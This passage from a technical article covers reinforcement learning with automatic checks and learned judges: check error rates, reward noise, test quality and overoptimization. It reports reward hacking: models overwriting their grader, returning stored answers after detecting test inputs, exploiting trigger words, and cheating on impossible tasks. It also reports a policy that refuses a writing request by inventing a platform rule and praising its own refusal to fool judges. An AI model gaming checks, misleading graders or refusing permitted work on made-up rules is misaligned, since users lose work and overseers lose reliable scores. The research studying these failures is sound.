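With four attempts per question, the usual method barely improved on the untrained model's score of 25.5%. With eight, most of the difference between the methods disappeared. Those runs also used a different token limit and combined more data in each update, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole improvement.

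The 45-point difference may not reflect mathematical skill. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, with a 512-token limit, the same untrained model was correct on 81.4% of single attempts. Nie and colleagues don't explain the gap between 25.5% and 81.4%. Perhaps the model could already solve most of the questions but didn't finish in time or put its answer in the expected format, and the fixed advantages taught it to do so sooner. In that separate test, the two trained models scored 85.3% and 93.2%, a difference of 8 points. The benefit of fixed advantages also didn't carry over to MATH-500, a harder set of problems, where they averaged 29.3% and the usual method 32.3%, with eight attempts per question and three runs each.

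Le and colleagues propose a more selective version, RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts). It handles mixed groups as GRPO does and changes only the uniform ones. In uniform groups, the size of each token's advantage depends on its *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the policy was when it chose that token. High entropy often marks a point where the reasoning could have gone several ways. In an all-pass group, high-entropy tokens get the largest increases. In an all-fail group, they get the smallest penalties, so that the policy can still try other continuations from the same point.

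This worked better than GRPO with the same number of attempts. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks rose by 2.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and by 5.2 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. The largest gain was 8.6 points, for Qwen3-8B-Base on olympiad problems. For several benchmarks, Le and colleagues tested the model repeatedly during training and reported its best result, so the true gains may be somewhat smaller.

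They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model and three of the benchmarks. The full method averaged 49.9% and GRPO 46.8%. Ignoring all-fail groups lowered the average to 47.8%, so those groups helped. But giving uniform groups plain advantages of 1 and −1 lowered it to 46.9%, practically the same as GRPO's.

That last result seems at odds with the large gain that Nie and colleagues found from the same plain advantages. The experiments differ in model, problems and group size, and a model that mainly needs to fix its format may benefit more from blunt corrections. RL-ZVP is also sensitive to the overall size of the new advantages. Halving it removed the gain, and tripling it made the model worse than one trained with GRPO.

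### What is left when nothing passes

Most of these remedies need at least one pass. Larger groups make a pass more likely, but they can't help if p is zero. Dynamic sampling discards every group in which all attempts fail, so a task the policy never passes contributes nothing to training, and if every task were like this, the batch would never fill. Doubling the advantage of rare passes also has no effect if there are no passes.

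Fixed advantages and RL-ZVP change the policy after an all-fail group, but they help little when the success rate p is very low. Nie and colleagues prove that penalizing these groups raises p on average. The average update is (1 − p)^(G−1) × ∇p, where ∇p is the change in the policy's parameters that raises p fastest. On a hard task the first factor is close to 1, but ∇p is p multiplied by the average direction that would make passing attempts more likely. The useful part of the update is therefore tiny when p is 0.001 and vanishes when p is zero.

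The cipher puzzle shows why. Making one wrong program less likely makes all other programs more likely, and almost all of those are wrong too. This can still help if the policy keeps repeating a few mistakes and a correct program is only slightly less likely than they are, but it can't guide a policy that has no realistic chance of writing a correct program. The result for the small Qwen3.5-2B fits this account. It answered 17.4% of GSM8K questions correctly both before training with fixed advantages and after 200 steps, which Nie and colleagues attribute to a success rate near zero on most of the questions.

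A success rate of one in a billion is as useless for training as a rate of zero, though a language model's rate is rarely exactly zero because it gives every token some probability. When every attempt fails, a pass/fail reward doesn't show which one came closest. To learn from such a task, the model needs either a reward that grades failures by degree or a change to the task, such as a hint or an easier version, that makes some attempts pass.

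## When an automatic check is wrong

A pass/fail reward reinforces every attempt that passes the check, including wrong ones. Suppose a check accepts correct attempts at rate t and wrong attempts at rate f. False negatives lower t, false positives raise f, and a perfect check has t = 1 and f = 0. On average, a correct attempt earns t − f more reward than a wrong one. If t is 0.86 and f is 0.05, the gap is 0.81, compared with 1 for a perfect check.

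The passes themselves look much worse when the policy seldom succeeds. If its success rate is p, correct attempts that pass make up tp of all attempts, and wrong attempts that pass make up f(1 − p). The share of passes that are wrong is therefore:

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + tp)

With t at 0.86, the formula gives these shares:

| Success rate p | f = 0.001 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
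| 0.1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 0.02 | 5.4% | 36% | 74% |
| 0.005 | 19% | 70% | 92% |

At a success rate of 0.02, there are 49 wrong attempts for every correct one, so a check that passes 5% of the wrong attempts passes mostly wrong work. To keep wrong work below a tenth of the passes, the false positive rate f must stay below about 0.2%. False negatives matter less here because, at a given success rate, the share of passes that are wrong depends only on the ratio of f to t, the fraction of correct attempts that pass. Lowering t from 1 to 0.86 increases that share no more than raising f by a sixth does.

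False positives also create updates where there would otherwise be none. On the cipher puzzle, about 92% of groups of 16 programs contain no correct program. If the tests pass 1% of wrong programs at random, about 15% of those groups will contain at least one false pass. A lone false pass gets the same large advantage as a lone genuine one.

### Random errors

Training can still work when most of the attempts that pass are wrong, provided the check's errors are random. A random false positive rewards a different wrong attempt each time, and similar attempts nearly always fail, so the penalties outweigh the rewards. Correct attempts pass 86% of the time, so they receive far more reward than penalty.

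Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. In their model, the success rate grows at this speed:

η × (t − f) / σ × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(q(1 − q)), where q = tp + f(1 − p) is the share of attempts that now pass. Every factor except t − f is positive, so the policy improves if t > f, gets worse if t < f, and drifts if they are equal. As long as t > f, random errors in the mathematical model change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. To test the role of t − f, Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the sign predicted.

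The formula also shows why checks on hard tasks need a low false-positive rate, even when the errors are random. On a task with a success rate of 0.02, a check with 14% false negatives and no false positives lets the policy learn at 93% of the speed of a perfect check. A check with 14% false positives and no false negatives has the same gap of 0.86, but the policy learns at only 33% of full speed because the false passes greatly increase σ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a consistent experimental result from Rad and colleagues. At a gap of 0.3, their model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

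Some experiments suggest that policies tolerate a lot of random error in the check. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, rewarding the share of tests passed. In some runs, they reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0%, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval for the change in score at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

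Reversing the rewards of whole groups is a mild error, though. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if a fraction r of the groups is affected, the average update is 1 − 2r times the clean one and still points the right way when r is below one half. It also has no effect on a group in which every attempt fails every test, because all the attempts still get the same score. Most groups on hard tasks are like this. Errors in individual attempts do affect these groups, and they do more harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards of 10% of individual attempts, Qwen3 8B's best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of groups and 90.0% with clean rewards. The 86.4% comes from only two runs.

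Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies by model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 problems, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Results for Qwen models on older mathematics benchmarks need particular caution, because Shao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with entirely random rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, that model can reproduce the rest in more than half of cases, so it has probably seen the benchmark. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain that prior exposure explains.

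Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the optimistic findings more directly. They rechecked a training set whose answers were supposedly all wrong and found correct answers among them. Models trained on answers that really were wrong did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. Real annotation mistakes in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5–12%. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, so these errors aren't random in the sense that Rad and colleagues' model requires.

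### Errors that a policy can exploit

The calculation with t and f is no longer valid when a policy can learn to exploit the check's errors, because f is an average over all wrong attempts and training changes which wrong attempts the policy makes.

The formula's prediction can be wrong when a trick always passes the check. Suppose the success rate is 0.02 and 5% of wrong attempts use such a trick, while all other wrong attempts fail. Then f is 0.05 and the gap is 0.81, so the formula predicts steady improvement. However, the trick earns the reward every time, whereas a correct attempt earns it only 86% of the time. The trick is also more common at the start, at 4.9 attempts in 100 compared with 2 correct ones. Training increases both at the expense of all other attempts, but the trick grows faster. As it spreads, f rises towards 1 and the gap becomes negative.

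Removing the false negatives wouldn't necessarily help. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of attempt are equally well rewarded, GRPO in their model converges on whichever was most common at the start. They prove this for different correct solutions, but GRPO uses only the rewards, so the same should hold for a wrong solution that always passes. On an easy task, correct solutions are usually much more common at the start than any wrong one that passes, but on a hard task they may not be.

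Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors on purpose. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums of decimal numbers, a task with a perfect check, and then altered the check in one way at a time:

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, at 20% or 50% | Slower learning, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, to a similar level |
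| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report a success rate of 85.6% with a clean check, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The "python" error did more damage because of how the model changed its behaviour to use the word. It only had to put "Certainly" in front of its normal working, but to use "python" it began writing code that it couldn't run and then made up the output.

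Egashira and colleagues measured whether attempts containing a given phrase were better or worse than average under the true check. Common phrases that came with worse attempts led to collapse, and phrases that came with better ones led to a plateau. Rare phrases that came with worse attempts faded because correct attempts outcompeted them. That last result is encouraging, but it requires some attempts to be correct. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu in which the policy could overwrite its own evaluator, and hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

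The check's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well the model performed after training. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a check that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. They then made it accept only those on one side. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the model ended up worse, apparently because the reward now pushed it steadily in one direction.

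Policies can also learn to avoid false negatives. When the check rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. This works only if the policy can find a form of correct answer that passes.

In the milder cases, using a perfect check on one step in ten was enough to keep the model's improvement from levelling off, though it was still delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the perfect check on one step in two. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working.

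### Matching answers

For mathematics, the usual check extracts the final answer and applies hand-written rules to decide whether it matches the reference. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often these rules are wrong. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label each one, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its labels agreed closely with people's. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model.

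All three checkers had a precision of about 99% or more, so nearly every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower, averaging 86% for the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, and 92–93% for the two that can interpret mathematical notation. In one typical false negative, a checker rejected an angle given as 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

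High precision doesn't guarantee a low f, the share of wrong answers that a check accepts. If a model answers 80% of the problems correctly, a check with 99% precision and 93% recall could accept almost 4% of wrong answers. For a policy with a success rate of 2%, two-thirds of the answers that check accepted would be wrong. The real rules are probably better than this, since most of the measured precisions rounded to 100%, but precision measured on a strong model isn't enough to predict how a check will behave with a weak one.

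Recall was lower on harder material and for stronger models. It was 78% to 88% on the most difficult of the four training sets, and 35% to 58% on a collection of general science questions. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower recall for strong models to the harder problems those models solve, which tend to have complicated answers. False negatives are therefore most common on the problems a policy can learn the most from.

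A comparison model can recover some of the rejected answers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with the rules alone and once with a hybrid, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model rechecked only the answers the rules had rejected. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with the rules and 57.3% with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues found a similar gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, using a small comparison model that added only 6% to the time per step.

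Making the comparison model more accurate then made training worse. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on labelled examples, which raised its recall on the answers rejected by the rules from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training steps, the policy learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the comparison model accepted. The policy's reward rose sharply while its true accuracy collapsed. Even the best checkpoint before the collapse averaged only 55.6%. On a second set of mathematics problems, training with the fine-tuned model gave 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rules alone.

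One fine-tuned comparison model, xVerify-3B, did not fail like this. It is *discriminative*, meaning it outputs a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues used it in the hybrid, the reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. In a separate test with 13 types of meaningless or misleading answer, xVerify accepted about 1% or fewer of the answers in each type reported in detail. The models that wrote out their reasoning were much easier to fool, possibly because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning before the model reaches its verdict.

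The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had worked well in training, accepted 23.6% of the answers that consisted only of meaningless symbols. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this flaw. If so, the same hybrid could fail with a stronger policy, and a successful training run is weak evidence that the check is safe to reuse.

Two benchmarks, both named VerifyBench, compare these checkers without any training. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 answers labelled by people, half of them correct. A widely used rule-based checker judged 45.9% of them correctly, and Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% correctly. The rule-based checker scored 83.6% on numeric answers but only 8.6% on text answers. Since a checker that rejected everything would score 50%, the benchmark presumably counts answers that the rules couldn't process as errors.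 The result shows that these rules don't suit text answers, but it doesn't show that they do worse than chance on mathematics.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had disagreed. The best model scored 72.6%, barely more than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every answer, since 709 of them are wrong. Without the reference answer, one model's accuracy on the ordinary set fell from 90% to 74%.

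The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers nearly 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained specifically for checking were the most accurate, with the best reaching 89% overall, but they tended to reject valid answers written in unusual forms. General models accepted more variations but were at greater risk of accepting wrong answers. Given the arithmetic above, the specialized models' errors are usually safer on hard tasks.

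### Tests that reject correct programs

Programming tests can pass wrong code and fail correct code. Many training tasks come from GitHub, where a developer has reported a problem and another has fixed it. The policy sees the report and must write its own fix, which hidden tests then check. The people who assemble these tasks usually confirm that the original fix passes, but they don't confirm that other correct fixes would.

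*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks. Two leading models looked for tests that required something missing from the report. For each suspicious test, the models wrote and ran an alternative fix that followed the report. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. In one case, the fix was supposed to add a warning message. The report didn't give the wording, but the test required the exact sentence that the original developers had written. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two happened to reproduce the sentence and passed, while four failed only because of the wording.

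These faults were most common among the SWE-Gym tasks that looked hardest. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, tried each task eight times. Failing all eight usually indicated a faulty task, since 74% of the tasks it never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On one task, adding a single sentence to the description raised the number of passes from zero to seven. Chen and colleagues discarded problems that Codex never solved, but they couldn't tell whether those problems were difficult or ambiguous.

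The verdicts depend on model judgments of what counts as a reasonable fix, though people's judgments showed a similar contrast. Two of the researchers independently examined 45 of the suspicious tests, and both reached the same verdict as the models on 33.

Discarding the unsolved tasks doesn't solve the problem, because those tasks contribute almost nothing to training anyway. The faulty tasks that the policy sometimes solves do more harm. They supplied 19.5% of the mixed groups in training, and in those groups the reward partly depended on guessing details that nobody had specified. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on several sets of 512 tasks, three times each, and tested it on two benchmarks of repository problems:

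| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The audited set matched the original in size and difficulty. Training on it gave a modest advantage of 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The results of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged across both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the originals. The audit removed faulty tasks and added sound hard ones, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

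### Tests that accept wrong programs

False positives were common in SWE-Gym too. Even among the audited tasks, 26% of the distinct fixes that passed were demonstrably wrong, usually because they broke something that no test covered. Zhang and colleagues wrote new tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong fixes. Training with the extra tests did not detectably change benchmark scores, although the benchmarks' own tests may also accept such fixes.

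*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) isolates the effect more cleanly. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems with either the original tests, about three per problem, or a replacement set of about 105 per problem. Zhang fixed the design in advance, including what would count as a meaningful difference. Across five 400-step runs with each set, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new problems, the two versions of the model had scores that differed by only 0.2 points, and the analysis could rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points.

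The errors were of a different kind from those in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the collapse seen there. The wrong programs that passed contained ordinary mistakes that the model already made before training, and their share of the rewards didn't grow during training. No single trick worked across many problems, so there was little for the policy to learn. On inspection, about half of the false passes were either acceptable programs that the larger test set had rejected or programs that nobody could confirm were wrong. Zhang repeated the design with two other small models and makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

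A stronger model may find errors that a small one never would. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write fixes that passed the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem, then ran each one alongside the original fix to check for differences in behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These figures include differences that a user might not care about, but for 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's fix behaved differently on an input mentioned in the problem report.

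The models in that audit were told to break the tests. Rajan examined 873 passing attempts made without such instructions, taken from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent. Without any human labelling, a model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and two further model reviews put the plausible range between 6.4% and 10.5%. Some were ordinary mistakes. Others handled only the exact case that a test covered, and one detected the tests' random inputs and returned stored answers.

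One of the main arguments for automatic checks is that a test's verdict on a given program doesn't depend on any model's ability. The contrast between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 qualifies this argument. The value of f does depend on the policy's ability, because a more capable policy can produce wrong programs that a weaker one couldn't. If a team measures f only on its starting policy, it may underestimate the value f has later in training.

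Better tests are hard to write automatically. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of the new tests that a model wrote to block known exploits also rejected the original, correct fix. Running each new test on the correct fix catches this mistake. Rajan eventually produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the agent's training data.

### Deliberate exploitation

The clearest evidence that models cheat on tests comes from tasks they can't solve honestly. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered programming tasks so that models could pass only by cheating. Frontier models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally did so more often. These conditions are unusual because an honest attempt always fails, but a model faces much the same situation when a task is too hard for it. Very hard tasks with weak tests may therefore encourage cheating, even if nobody intended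 them to be impossible.

Models exploit graders less often on ordinary tasks, and the rate varies widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 frontier models using software tools, in which models exploited the grading scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Strengthening the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task completion rate. This simple measure worked well, but the study did not train models against the improved graders.

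When training does reward cheating, a model can learn to cheat on almost every attempt. In Wu's experiments, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Wu identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied cheating, and reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it. This cut cheating to 24.9% of attempts and raised the success rate to 12.0%, though the result covers only one kind of exploit.

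Models can also learn to cheat from the examples they are trained on. Gupta and Joshi report that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Keeping only the examples that truly solved the task, instead of all those that passed the check, removed the problem.

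The harm may extend beyond the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learns to hack its rewards can misbehave much more broadly. This effect may depend on whether the model treats what it does as cheating. Zhang suggests that it doesn't in ordinary false positives, because it submits what looks like an honest attempt that happens to pass, but the MBPP experiment didn't test this.

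### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A check can mark the answer accurately and still reward bad reasoning, as when a small model wrote only "40" for the geometry problem and passed. Proof checkers avoid this within a proof, since every step must be valid, but they can't verify that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Most other checks test only the result. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the model was supposed to discover a general rule, but the check tested only how it labelled particular cases. One trained model listed the labels one by one, without finding any rule, on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

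Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers makes its written reasoning more meaningful. To see whether the reasoning affects the answer, they cut the reasoning off at each token in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. To see whether the reasoning is sufficient to reach the answer, they removed the answer from it and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer with and without seeing the question. If the reasoning is sufficient, seeing the question should make no difference.

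When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, the first measure fell on 19 of them and the second on 17. On 18, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer by the end of training. On one of these, a matrix puzzle, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

On the puzzles where the reasoning hardly mattered, a version of the model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. The model could therefore often solve these puzzles without writing anything down, so low scores on these measures don't mean that its answers came from luck. But a reward for correct answers didn't train it to keep its explanation useful, which matters most to people who read the reasoning to check or monitor the model. Yu and colleagues report two remedies: a little supervised fine-tuning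 on good reasoning beforehand, or an extra reward for the two measures. Training with the extra reward matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

Luck is a bigger problem when the answer is easy to guess. If a question has m options, a wrong line of reasoning ends in the right answer about 1/m of the time, which has the same effect as a false positive rate of 1/m. If a policy can solve a four-option question in 2% of attempts and guesses on the rest, 92% of its passes are guesses. If the answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, and the policy guesses evenly among them, less than 5% of its passes are guesses.

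Guessable questions also look like ideal training tasks. When a model guesses at random on a four-option question, about 99% of its groups of 16 attempts contain both passes and failures, so a filter that keeps tasks with mixed results will keep that question.

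## Learned judges that score work without a known answer

A learned judge can grade work that has no reference answer or test, but if the policy rarely solves a task, the judge may not be able to solve it either.

### How a judge arrives at a score

A reward model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, where a person or another model has marked one as better. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, give the standard training objective, the Bradley-Terry loss:

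L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the task, y₁ is the better attempt, y₂ is the worse one and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that y₁ is better. Suppose y₁ is the correct cipher program A and y₂ is the flawed program B. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, so training makes a larger correction to raise A's score relative to B's.

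The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a task leaves it unchanged. The scores can rank attempts at one task, which is enough for GRPO because it compares attempts within a group. But they aren't probabilities of being correct, which is a problem for a team that wants to accept anything scoring above 0.9. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, converted a leading reward model's scores directly into probabilities and got 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47.

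A language model prompted to act as a judge needs no training pairs. Its prompt contains the task, the attempt and an instruction to give, for example, a whole number from 0 to 9. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gets a finer score by multiplying each number by the probability the judge assigns to it and adding the results. A judge that assigns 60% to 7 and 40% to 8 returns 7.4, which separates attempts that would otherwise all get 7.

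A *reasoning judge* writes an analysis before it gives a score. It may work through the problem, look for a counterexample or compare the attempt with its own solution. A rubric grader breaks the assessment into smaller criteria. A rubric for the cipher might give 3 points for moving the last letter of each full group to the front and 2 points for leaving a short last group unchanged. Attempt B meets only the 3-point criterion, so its reward is 3/5, or 0.6.

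Judges can also compare attempts in pairs, in which case an attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The choice of judge greatly affects the cost of grading a group of eight rollouts:

| Judge | Work for eight rollouts |
|---|---|
| Reward model | 8 readings, with no text to generate |
| Prompted model that gives only a score | 8 readings, with one token to generate for each |
| Reasoning judge | 8 written analyses |
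| Rubric with ten criteria, each judged separately | 80 judgments |
| Comparison of every pair | 28 comparisons, or 56 with each pair in both orders |

Judges often favour a rollout because of its position in the prompt, so Aggarwal and colleagues show each pair in both orders. They also tried reducing the number of judgments to 14 by comparing every rollout with one chosen at random.

Judges that reason need a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run their reasoning judge as to train the policy, and comparing pairs took about six times as long as scoring attempts individually. But longer analyses made the judge more accurate. As their average length rose from 43 to 982 tokens, the judge's agreement with a much larger model rose from 80 to 89, where 100 is perfect agreement.

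Some leading developers accept these drawbacks. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4's training replaced reward models with a judge that follows a rubric, and the model being trained is also the judge. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and ranks attempts in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

Reinforcing work that a judge overrates may do little harm at first, because better work usually gets a higher score. But once the policy has made the easier improvements, exploiting the judge's mistakes may be the easiest way to raise the score further. The score then keeps rising while the true quality levels off or falls, which is called *overoptimization*.

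Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to random errors in a judge's scores. Suppose a judge gives 1 to a correct attempt and 0 to a wrong one, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If half the attempts are correct, correctness accounts for 96% of the variance in the scores. If only 1 in 200 is correct, as with Codex on the cipher, correctness accounts for 33%. In a group with no correct attempts, all the variance comes from the random errors, and GRPO still turns them, however small, into full-sized advantages. Score differences between failed attempts help only if they reflect how close each attempt came to being correct.

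In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization using a large reward model in place of human graders, who would have been too expensive to use throughout training. They used the large model to label data for smaller reward models, then trained policies against the smaller ones. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls.

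Liu and colleagues repeated this design with newer models. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in place of human judgment and trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general user requests for up to 1,200 steps. When the judge gave a score without reasoning, most policies eventually got the maximum of 9 from it, but in every case gpt-oss-120b's score had fallen by the end. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither the 14-billion-parameter judge nor a penalty on the policy for moving away from its starting point prevented it.

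### High scores for refusing to answer

Reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. When policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose along with the judges' own. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policy had learned to mislead both models. One user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The Llama-3.1-8B policy refused on the grounds that platform rules prohibited it from writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, an assessment praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. All 100 outputs they inspected used the same strategy. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the model still failed to detect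 it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing section, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. This second policy made up extra requirements that its own answer already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request.

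These scores therefore measured how well the model misled judges, and a team that relied on them would have released a model that refuses to write essays. The two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the result depends partly on the policy.

Testing the judges before training would not have revealed the danger. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but no reasoning had an agreement of 89.7 with gpt-oss-120b, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 89.3. Yet only the policy trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge got worse by gpt-oss-120b's scores. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When they learned without that reasoning, policies trained against them also got worse by gpt-oss-120b's scores. Judges that learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have picked up its weaknesses too, so that a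 policy that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

### Can a model judge work it couldn't produce?

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It is hard to find the prime factors of a large number, but easy to multiply them and compare the result. A program can do that check, so such problems don't need a learned judge. It is less clear whether checking is still much easier than solving when the check requires understanding.

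In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step in three models' solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and each model then judged the steps in its own solutions. The results are somewhat encouraging because, on nearly all the problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The two shares would be equal if a model accepted every step, so the difference means that it rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. Rewarding whole solutions accurately is still harder, because a single missed error can make a wrong solution pass.

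Results for judging whole answers are less encouraging. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without reference answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all well behind today's best. On mathematics problems that the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts on average, stronger judges did little better than weaker ones, and accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the best. This figure weights correct and wrong answers equally, so guessing would score 50%.

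At 65% accuracy, the judge accepts correct answers at a rate only 0.3 higher than wrong ones. In Rad and colleagues' experiment with noisy checks, the same gap, t − f, lowered the model's score by about 5 to 6 points. If the judge errs equally often on correct and wrong answers, it accepts 65% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones. For a policy with a 2% success rate, about 96% of the accepted answers would then be wrong.

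On harder problems, the judges in Zhou and colleagues' tests mainly became worse at recognizing correct answers. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected a correct one. When judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, their analysis contained a mistake in solving the problem 39% of the time.

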